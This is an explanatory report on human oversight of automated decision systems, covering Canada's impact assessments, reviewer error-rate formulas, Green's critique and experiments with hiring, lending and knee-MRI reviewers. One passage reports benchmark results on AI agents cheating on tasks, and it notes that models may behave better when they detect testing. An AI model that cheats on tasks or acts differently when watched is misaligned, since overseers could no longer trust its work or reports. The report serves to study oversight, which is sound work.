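Peer review is the main protection against a wrong score. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, expert reviewers first compare the department's answers with the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers should have at least five years of relevant experience, or a combination of education and experience that the department accepts, and should disclose any conflicts of interest. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

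However, the department chooses the reviewers, who may assess its documents without reproducing the system's outputs. For example, they could confirm that the department tested the transcription software on non-native speakers without running any recordings themselves. Level I systems get no peer review, so if wrong or missing answers lower a system's score to level I, reviewers have no chance to find the mistake.

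### Published assessments and the criticism of the tool

Departments' published assessments show how the levels work in practice, but they used earlier versions of the questionnaire, whose scores are not comparable with current ones. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a raw score of 30 and level I for a tool that helps prioritise employment-insurance work. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC, 2023) reported a raw score of 52, 35 mitigation points and level II for a set of tools, and added that it might keep the tools' rules secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system. In both cases the final score equals the raw score, so neither system received the deduction. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* also lists an assessment of a staffing pilot called Knockri. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which maintains the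 questionnaire, published that assessment in February 2024.

IRCC has chosen to provide more oversight than level II requires. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* describes a tool that automatically approves the eligibility of routine visitor-visa applicants from overseas. An officer then assesses whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. Digital Watch's *Canada's IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services* reports that the department will avoid autonomous systems that can refuse applications. IRCC therefore treats favourable and unfavourable outputs differently, whereas the directive's rule on human decisions applies to the whole system. The hiring department could do the same by letting the system invite people to interview but not reject them.

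Data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, peer-reviewed one of the immigration department's models, which assesses eligibility for work permits under International Experience Canada. According to IRCC's *Peer review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, they checked the impact assessment, the quality of the model, the measures to control risk and the risk that would remain once the model was running. Reviewers from another ministry have some distance from the project, but they still work for the same government.

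Critics have objected to both the questionnaire's content and how departments use it. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines a completed assessment of a Canadian tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. The assessment contains little discussion of why the tool might produce undesirable effects. The paper also criticises the opening questions because they seem subjective and allow only yes-or-no answers, with no room to elaborate. One is whether the algorithmic process "will be difficult to interpret or explain". The answer matters for oversight, but a "yes" does not show whether a reviewer lacks the reasons for a score, the underlying evidence or both.

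The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reported that departments had published only 18 assessments by spring 2024, five years after the directive took effect. The government has since set up a public register of its AI systems, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries. A compliance rate can't be calculated from these two numbers, because the directive covers only systems used in administrative decisions and many of the 409 may fall outside it. Das and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic silences" for the way such a register shapes what the public learns about government AI. A register can describe a tool's developer, technical capabilities and expected efficiency without showing how much time an officer has to question the tool's output.

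The government has mostly responded with revisions. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that officials at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat call the assessment a work in progress. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and sign a summary of how the system meets the directive's requirements. The Secretariat would publish an overview of these summaries every year. The review also proposed dropping the duty to release source code, on the grounds that no other federal policy still required it.

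The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* confirms that the 2025 update added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, and more space for explanations. These changes address part of the criticism in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*. However, the algorithm section was still worth only 15 points in the October 2025 version, so fuller answers about a model may inform the peer reviewers but have little effect on the level.

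*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the AI governance and safety organisation AIGS Canada, recommends continuous monitoring, more human oversight and mandatory safety cases, as well as better questions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation use comparable safeguards, and AIGS Canada thinks the most advanced government systems could do enough harm to justify them. A safety case would be excessive for software that sorts routine claims. For a system that refuses benefits, the department would have to explain why its reviewers can be expected to catch errors, which a points total does not require.

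### How banks grade their models

Banks have long treated complexity as a separate reason for scrutiny. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Model risk is the possibility of loss or other harm from a model that is wrong or misused. The supervisors said this risk increases with the model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs and assumptions, how widely the bank uses it and how much depends on the result. They expected banks to test complex and important models more rigorously, and to have models challenged by people with the competence to find weaknesses, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to get the models changed.

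In 2023, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority similarly told banks to grade models by materiality (how much depends on them) and complexity. For newer techniques, the complexity grade can reflect how well people can interpret and explain the model.

Grading risk and technical complexity separately preserves information that Canada's total loses. Two systems could both score 60 points, which puts them at level II, even though one applies a few published rules to decisions with serious consequences and the other is an opaque model that makes minor decisions. They need different kinds of oversight. An officer can check the first system's decisions against the rules. For the second, having a specialist test the model now and then would be more useful than having clerks look at individual outputs they cannot explain.

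The bank rules mainly cover checks on the model itself and do not specify whether a person should approve each loan. Basing these checks on a complexity grade is sensible, because specialists can run a model thousands of times with altered inputs, while the officer handling one application sees a single result. A hiring department could similarly use the impact on applicants to decide who makes the final decision, and the complexity of the system to decide how deeply and how often specialists test it.

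### Why complexity pulls in two directions

A complex system can fail in more ways that its designers did not foresee, and its mistakes are harder for a reviewer to recognise. More errors can therefore reach applicants, because the system may be wrong more often and the reviewer may catch fewer of its mistakes.

Opacity can make it hard for people to check a system's output. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes systems that produce rapid estimates for people to act on without giving them an objective way to assess those estimates. A recruiter who sees a suitability score of 38 per cent and no reasons can either accept it or spend five minutes watching the recording and assessing the applicant herself, which removes most of the time the system was meant to save. An official who receives a fraud score calculated from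 thousands of transactions may have no practical way of reaching an independent view. More time would help the recruiter, but the official needs a system that shows which transactions raised the score, or a simpler model.

Organisations need to check for drift repeatedly, but reviewing cases one by one is a poor way to find it, as with the hospital's new scanner. Drift also makes what reviewers have learned less reliable. A recruiter who has worked out that the system underrates people with a certain accent can correct for it until the vendor updates the transcription module. The update may replace that error with a new one while she keeps looking for the old one. The department could keep a fixed set of recordings that experienced recruiters have rated and run them through the system every month. This would reveal changes in the software, but the department would also need to add newly rated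 recordings to detect changes in the applicants.

The override records in Canada's 2024 draft could provide another warning, but they are hard to interpret. If recruiters begin to reverse 8 per cent of rejections instead of 3 per cent, the model may have got worse, or a new colleague may be stricter. A fall in overrides could mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking. The department would have to recheck a sample of the files to tell which.

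When a system makes decisions quickly, one fault can affect many people before anyone notices it, and reviewers have less time to examine each case. At five minutes a recording, a recruiter can check about 90 in a day of seven and a half hours. If the system rejects 500 people a day, checking every rejection takes six recruiters who do nothing else. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* warns that human review scales poorly and creates bottlenecks and delays when there are many requests. Reviewers also become less attentive and consistent as they tire from making so many decisions.

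When a system has to act quickly, human oversight is often more useful before or after a decision than during it. Hiring decisions can usually wait a few days, but a bank has to block suspicious card payments within seconds, so nobody can approve each decision first. The bank can limit in advance what the system may do, for example by letting it hold a payment but not close an account, and have staff review the blocked payments soon afterwards.

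Long chains of actions combine all of these difficulties, and a low error rate per step can still lead to a high error rate for the whole task. Suppose an AI agent takes 40 steps to arrange an interview round, including reading applications, looking up records, ranking people, checking calendars and sending invitations. If each step is correct 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are correct is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 per cent, so about one run in three would contain at least one error. Real agents don't follow this model exactly, because they sometimes correct their own mistakes and one mistake can cause several more.

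Checking every step at 30 seconds each would take 20 minutes per run, probably longer than arranging the interviews by hand. Checking only the final invitations would be quick, but the reviewer wouldn't see that the agent had read the wrong applicant's record at step 12. One solution is to set the level of oversight for each type of action instead of for the whole agent. The agent could look up calendars freely, have a sample of its rankings checked every day, and wait for a person's approval before it sends a rejection or deletes a file.

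Such tiers direct attention to the steps that are hardest to undo, but they are less reliable when individually harmless steps cause harm in combination. For example, an agent allowed to read applications and write calendar entries could copy an applicant's request for a disability adjustment into an entry that the whole office can see. The organisation therefore also needs to review complete runs from time to time and limit which permissions an agent can hold together.

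### Grading systems by how they behave

Questionnaires describe a system's purpose and design, but two systems with the same answers can behave very differently. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for AI agents in its "Frontier Hazard Tracker". Across 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which agents cheated on their tasks ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A department that built the same interview-scheduling agent on each of these models would give nearly the same answers to Canada's questions, because the purpose, data and people affected would be the same. But it would have good reason to supervise the Gemini agent much more closely.

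Measuring behaviour also avoids the problem of unknown answers, since a department can test a model that the vendor refuses to explain. But the results are only as relevant as the tests. A model that rarely cheats on tasks might still misjudge someone with a poor microphone or transcribe some accents badly. A model may also behave better when it can detect that it is being tested. Error rates also do not measure harm. An agent that cheats in 1 per cent of runs could be acceptable for booking rooms but not for refusing asylum claims, so the organisation would still need something like Canada's impact questions to decide which error rate it can tolerate.

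The most useful figures would come from the organisation's own task. The hiring department could take 200 recordings of people whom experienced recruiters consider suitable, including many with poor sound, and count how many the system rejects. Even if it rejected none and the cases were independent, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 15 in every 1,000 suitable applicants like those tested. Before the test, the department would have to decide which results would lead it to check every rejection and which would allow it to check only a sample. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

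## The conditions under which a human reviewer can reduce harm

Testing shows how often a system is wrong, but an organisation also needs to know whether a human reviewer would improve the results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a reviewer must meet to reduce risk. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome (causal power), know enough about the case (epistemic access), be in command of her own actions (self-control) and want to prevent the harm (fitting intentions).

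### The four conditions and what happens without them

A reviewer has causal power if she can do something that would avert the harm. She has none if the stop button is broken or her workplace ignores her objections by default. How much power she needs depends on the system. Someone overseeing a factory robot may have to halt it at once, while someone overseeing software that assesses university applicants may only have to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. In the hiring company, a recruiter who can reverse a rejection on screen has little causal power if the interview places are already full.

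Epistemic access means knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it. The recruiter lacks it if nobody has told her that a poor microphone can lower a score. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. The garbled transcripts result from problems with the input, so a recruiter who has learned only to interpret scores could easily miss them.

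A reviewer has self-control if she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, who may lose self-control because the job is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Lack of sleep can have the same effect. The cause is often how the employer designed the job, so a more conscientious employee may not do much better.

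A reviewer lacks fitting intentions if, for example, he is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A more ordinary example is a manager who must both correct unfair scores and invite only the best candidates. If correcting unfairness means inviting people who look less suitable, she has a reason to leave the scores alone. Making reviewers accountable can help or hurt. A recruiter who must write a report after every override may pay closer attention, or she may let a doubtful score stand because she isn't sure she could justify changing it.

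On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A recruiter who has no time to open the recordings is therefore not responsible for missing a garbled transcript, even if the company's records name her as the reviewer.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. An organisation could also believe that it has met all four conditions and have a reviewer who makes outcomes worse. For example, a rested, well-meaning recruiter with full authority might reverse correct rejections almost as readily as wrong ones. She would lack epistemic access, because she can't tell which scores are wrong, but the company would have to count her mistakes to find this out, since her job description wouldn't show it.

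### When review lowers the number of errors

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. After review, the errors she missed remain, and she has added some of her own. The new error rate is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if this is lower than *e*, which means that she must correct more errors than she introduces: *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for *e* gives a threshold:

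*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

Suppose a hypothetical reviewer catches 30 per cent of errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of correct outputs. Her review lowers the error rate only if the system is wrong more than 6.25 per cent of the time (0.02 / 0.32). If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, her review raises the error rate to 5.4 per cent, because there are so many correct outputs that her wrong changes outnumber the errors she catches.

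| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Caught | Introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | about 20 | about 27 |

Making a system more accurate can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful. If the vendor cuts the error rate from 20 to 5 per cent, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that she might wrongly change. The company ends up with 54 errors instead of 156, but it would have only 50 if she stopped reviewing. She may also catch a smaller share of the errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that vigilance declines when obvious failures are rare. If she caught only 15 per cent of errors and still wrongly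 changed 2 per cent of correct outputs, her threshold would rise to almost 12 per cent.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *d* to *f*. A reviewer who makes half as many changes of both kinds has the same threshold but does less good or less harm. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the error rate unchanged. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, to distinguish sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can detect errors, and response bias is how readily she reports one on given evidence. Telling recruiters to be more suspicious changes their response bias, so they will probably catch more errors but also spoil more correct outputs. Letting them see the transcript beside the recording could improve their sensitivity.

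The company can also choose which files she reviews. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recordings have poor sound and account for 25 of the 50 errors. If she checks only those 100, she catches seven or eight errors and introduces two, so the total falls to about 44. The error rate among the other 900 is 2.8 per cent, well below her threshold, so reviewing them as well would add more errors than it removed.

The formula assumes that the reviewer replaces every error she catches with the right answer, and that someone can establish what the right answer is. The right answer is hardest to establish when the suspected error is unfairness. Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that the organisation must first choose a standard of fairness, and two reasonable standards could give different values of *d* and *f* for the same reviewer.

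### When one kind of error is worse than the other

A missed error and a wrongful change are seldom equally bad, but counting errors treats them as if they were. If a missed error is *k* times as bad as a wrongful change, review reduces total harm when *e* is above *f* / (*kd* + *f*). When *k* is 5, the same reviewer's threshold falls from 6.25 to about 1.3 per cent.

In the hiring company, suppose 5 per cent of the 1,700 rejected applicants, or 85 people, were suitable. The recruiter invites about 25 of them to interview, along with about 32 who were not suitable, so the number of errors rises from 85 to about 92. However, her mistakes lead to wasted interviews, while the errors she corrects would have denied people a chance at the job. Considering only these errors, the review is worthwhile if a wrongful rejection matters at least 1.3 times or so as much as a wasted interview. The review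 also takes 142 hours of listening, or between five and six hours for each suitable applicant she invites, and the company has to decide whether that is a reasonable use of her time.

Wrongly overruling the software can also do more harm than wrongly accepting its output. When a radiologist checks scans that the software has flagged, a false alarm that she accepts may lead to an unnecessary test, but a real bleed that she dismisses may go untreated. If dismissing a real bleed is ten times as bad as accepting a false alarm, and her rates are the same as the recruiter's, her review helps only when more than 40 per cent of the flags are false.

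Efforts to catch more errors often produce more false alarms. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of skin photographs, where finding more cancerous lesions typically means classifying more harmless ones as cancer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in language models that check other systems' work. Giving these AI reviewers a detailed record of the steps behind each output reduced the share of errors they missed from 1.4 per cent to zero, but raised the share of correct outputs they wrongly flagged from 39 to 60 per cent. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means seven fewer missed errors and 105 more false alarms, so the detailed record is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 5 per cent of the items were flawed and the rates stayed the same, it would have to do about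 285 times as much harm. Human reviewers may respond differently to such records, but an organisation that measures only missed errors would not notice a rise in false alarms from either kind of reviewer.

### Twelve assumptions that organisations get wrong

The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight that it considers mistaken or too optimistic. The first two in the table concern the technology, the next seven the interaction between people and systems, and the last three the reviewers themselves.

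| Assumption | Why it can be wrong |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | Real conditions vary, and some cases were rare in the training data |
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | It may not detect that a case is unusual, or may have no means of handing it over |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | A recommendation can steer the person's choice |
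| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The person may accept the output because a machine produced it |
| The reviewer has the authority to decide | She may fear the consequences of an override |
| People and machines work better together | They can combine their weaknesses, such as human slowness and machine inflexibility |
| The reviewer has the means to override | The interface may give her too little information or respond too slowly |
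| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation can make a wrong output more convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a system's shortcomings | Errors may be subtle, and managers may test the system less because someone checks it |
| The reviewer knows what to do | Many organisations give no clear rules on when to intervene |
| The reviewer is able to do it | People cope badly when they must suddenly take over |
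| The reviewer has fitting intentions | Targets for speed or profit can outweigh concern for the people affected |

The EDPS illustrates most of these assumptions with a single case or study, so the list shows that each can fail but not how often. It is still useful for finding weak points in a plan. For instance, if the hiring company has recruiters review only recordings with a sound warning, it assumes that the system will pass unusual cases to a person. But a recording may have perfect sound and still confuse the transcription software because of the applicant's accent, and no recruiter would review it.

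The EDPS also recommends that deployers treat a system as if it operated autonomously when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. The hiring company would then ask whether it would let the software reject people on its own. If it would not, and recruiters nearly always agree with the scores, their approval should not reassure the company much.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

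*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that policymakers should stop relying on human oversight to protect people from harmful algorithms. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts, and found three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, emphasise human discretion. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

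Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions can lead to nominal review, and a right to request human review afterwards puts the burden on someone whom the decision has already harmed. Green concludes from experiments and field studies that people tend to override the system when it is right and follow it when it is wrong, so giving them discretion helps little. Policies that call for meaningful involvement require reviewers to have authority, understand the system and weigh its advice independently. Green replies that many officials already have the authority and use it badly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. In terms of the formula, he thinks *d* is usually too low for the *f* that comes with it.

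Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Green considers judging a prediction harder than making one.

Green's second objection is that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence serves no purpose, and if it does change sentences, the court's doubts about its accuracy still apply. He also argues that if an agency trusts a system only because staff will often override it, the agency should improve the system or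 stop using it.

Human oversight also shifts blame from the leaders and vendors who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Detroit's police chief, for example, blamed poor investigative work for a wrongful arrest that followed a false facial recognition match. In Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility, staff who lack the power or knowledge to prevent a harm are not morally responsible for it, which supports Green on this point.

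The 41 documents are not a representative sample. Green found them through searches, academic literature and news stories, and ten concern US criminal-justice and child-welfare tools that he chose partly because they were controversial. The counts therefore show the range of policies better than they show how common each type is. His claim about what people can do can also be challenged, because it depends on which systems and reviewers researchers have studied. He himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His argument about legitimacy is harder to answer, because it would apply even if reviewers were excellent. A reviewer who corrected every false match in an unjust surveillance programme would not make it just, and would make it harder to oppose.

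Green also uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output. So his criticism does not apply directly to staff who search a hospital's records for recurring errors or monitor average scores across groups of applicants.

### Institutional oversight in two stages

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which requires a government agency to justify a system before using it. In the first stage, the agency explains in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. It must rule out uses that violate fundamental rights, and then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can handle most of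 the decision, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions.

If the agency plans to combine people and an algorithm, it must also show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would use the system. The agency would go ahead only if the tests suggested that staff could oversee the algorithm and that it would improve their decisions. It would then keep monitoring the system, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

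In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests something like the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency must publish a proposal and respond to public comments.

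This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system, and it would require evidence about reviewers that an impact questionnaire does not collect. It would be slow and expensive, so Green limits it to high-stakes decisions. A private company could adopt the first stage without much change, but it has no obvious equivalent of a city council. An ethics board could read the justification and refuse approval, though a company-appointed board cannot provide democratic consent.

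### Designing and testing oversight

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but warn against dismissing it before anyone has defined what would make it effective. They cite research on a system that proposes a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the system decides; otherwise a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, the person and the system together were more accurate when the person had to choose from the set.

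Gaube and colleagues apply the same idea of deliberate design to the hiring system. The person who oversees individual cases checks the sound quality, the applicant's accent and the word error rate (the share of words the software transcribes wrongly). She reports problems to colleagues who track ratings across groups of applicants, and they tell her when they find a pattern. She therefore has specific signs of trouble to look for, which is much easier than guessing whether a score of 38 per cent is too low.

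Adding a second reviewer can reduce or increase errors, depending on the rule for combining the two judgements. The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which two people review critical decisions. Suppose two recruiters each have the catch rate and false-change rate used earlier, and make their mistakes independently. If the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, letting either recruiter change an output leaves about 62 errors. Requiring both to agree on a change leaves about 46, because two people rarely spoil the same correct output, although they catch only 9 per cent of the system's errors. Real reviewers often make the same mistakes, especially if one sees the other's decision first, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

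An organisation can also measure its reviewers' performance. In airport security, Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends this kind of exercise to keep reviewers attentive. The hiring company could insert recordings with known transcription errors into a recruiter's normal workload and estimate *d* from how many she catches. To estimate *f*, it would also need to insert correctly scored recordings.

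Testing of this kind takes a lot of work. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast it with checklists, which are cheap but can confirm that a recruiter received training without showing that she notices errors. They note that empirical tests need specialist staff, that results may not carry over to another setting, and that it is unclear when to repeat a test after a system update or a change of personnel. Tests also require many cases. If a recruiter caught 15 of 50 planted errors and wrongly changed 20 of 1,000 correct outputs, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 19 and 44 per cent. Combining the extremes for both rates, her threshold could be between 3 and 14 per cent. Even for this imprecise estimate, reviewing the 1,050 recordings at five minutes each would take nearly 90 hours.

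Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but a company with complete paperwork and review in name only could pass the checklist and never be tested. Testing a few reviewers at random, regardless of the company's paperwork, would avoid that problem.

### Reasons for human review other than accuracy

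An organisation may have good reasons to involve a person even if she doesn't reduce the number of errors. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a human in the loop can play, and correcting the system is only one of them. A person may also:

- take over or stop the system in an emergency
- give reasons for a decision
- protect the dignity of the people it affects
- bear liability or blame
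- stand in for other people or for human values
- slow the process down
- keep a job that would otherwise disappear
- help users deal with the system.

The paper doesn't endorse all of these roles. It argues that policymakers rarely say which one they have in mind, and that nobody can judge whether the person is succeeding without knowing this.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, connect human oversight with fairness in two ways that counting errors would not measure. An AI system cannot be liable in law, so assigning oversight to a person helps to establish who must answer for an unfair result. A person can also respond to individual circumstances. In their example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps doing badly and learns that the student has an undiagnosed illness or cares for younger siblings. Even if the marks are correct, the teacher can then offer a later deadline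 or another form of assessment.

These reasons affect where in the process a person is most useful, but they do not justify nominal review. A recruiter who clears 300 files an hour cannot explain a rejection or consider anyone's circumstances, and holding her liable for the results would be unfair for the reasons Green gives. Explanation and appeal require someone with time to listen to the applicant and authority to reopen the case, which may be a different job from checking scores before the letters go out. Even if checking every rejection adds errors, the hiring company might still owe rejected applicants a conversation with a person. Applicants who appeal may also know about a problem the system missed, such as a microphone that failed halfway through an answer. The error rate among appeals could therefore be well above the reviewer's threshold even when the rate among all rejections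 is below it.

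## Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

Experimenters can choose cases with known answers, so they can count how many errors people catch and how many correct outputs they spoil.

### Hiring and lending with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). It first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. In one task, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In another, they received a loan of 100 points (worth about €4.30), which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

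The team then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The human resources professionals chose whom to hire for the adding task, and the banking professionals chose whom to lend money to. Of these participants, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's grades. The instructions for the generic AI group included a warning that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose did well, so they had a reason to take good advice.

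Participants mostly disregarded the AI's recommendations. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The table compares the average result of the applicants they chose with that of the applicants the AI recommended.

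| Group | Points repaid: people's choices | Points repaid: AI's choices | Correct sums: people's choices | Correct sums: AI's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| No AI | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |

Without AI, the professionals did about as well as random selection, and access to the AI did not improve their results. The AI's measured lead is probably too large, because the models had been trained on the results of the same applicants the professionals chose among, and the team had no separate group for testing the models.

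Without AI recommendations, participants tended to favour women and Germans. The generic AI led them to choose more men and fewer Italians. The fair AI removed the gap between men and women, but German participants who used it still favoured Germans. The team's two publications differ on how the generic AI affected gender bias. According to the conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the generic AI turned a bias against men into a bias against women. According to the longer report, the gap was smaller with either AI and reversed only among male participants.

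Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The participants often ignored the grades, which fits that conclusion, but the grades still affected whom they chose. The software's biases may therefore still affect who gets the job at a company whose recruiters disagree with the software almost half the time.

Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Some researchers had feared that prejudiced users could treat a fair AI's grades as a baseline and adjust them more precisely towards the people they prefer, but this did not happen.

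The experiment is a hard test of human judgement in one respect, because the professionals saw only the facts about each applicant that the generic AI used and had no extra information to contribute. A recruiter who can listen to a recording and hear that the microphone is failing is in a much better position to review a recommendation. The results apply more to people who see only a profile and a grade, which is how some companies organise the first round of selection.

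### What the professionals said about their employers

After the experiment, the team interviewed 13 participants for an hour each, and seven of them later joined group workshops. The interviewees generally saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched the company's strategy. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

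In the questionnaire, the professionals had rated fairness about as important as efficiency, and 71 per cent said their company had a diversity policy. But most interviewees did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but their answers suggest why a reviewer with full authority to override a biased recommendation might leave it alone. Sterz and colleagues call this problem a lack of fitting intentions.

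The interviewees also wanted feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, and clearer rules on when to override the system. The finance professionals mentioned feedback more often. A lender eventually learns whether a customer repaid, but a recruiter never finds out how the people she rejected would have done. The hiring company could provide some of this information by interviewing a few applicants rejected by both the system and the recruiter.

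Participants' accounts of their own behaviour were unreliable. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed its recommendations. The two groups with AI rated their systems as equally fair, although the instructions had told one group that its system could discriminate. A staff survey would therefore not have detected the problem. For these reasons, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

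### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

People made much better use of AI in a laboratory experiment in Beijing. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals judged from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 200 knees whether a ligament had ruptured. Each clinician read all the scans once with an AI diagnosis and once without, at least 14 days apart. The researchers randomised which came first. The screen showed the AI's confidence. Beforehand, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to depend on the system, particularly when its confidence was low.

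With AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent and the time per scan fell from 14 to about 9 seconds. In 833 of the 8,000 readings, the clinician used a correct AI diagnosis to fix an answer they had got wrong alone. In 132 readings, the clinician had been right alone but gave a wrong answer when the AI was wrong. The researchers counted these 132 errors, 45.5 per cent of the 290 that clinicians made with AI, as automation bias.

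That percentage is a share of the errors that remained when people used the AI, and it is high partly because the AI had removed so many other errors. The 132 cases were 1.7 per cent of all readings, and the AI corrected about six answers for each one it made wrong. Some of the 132 may not be automation bias, because people who read a difficult scan twice sometimes change their minds anyway.

The AI alone was right in about 91 per cent of the readings. The clinicians and the AI together therefore did better than either alone, which is the most demanding goal that Gaube and colleagues set for human oversight. This was possible because they usually made different mistakes, and both were wrong on the same scan in only about 2 per cent of readings.

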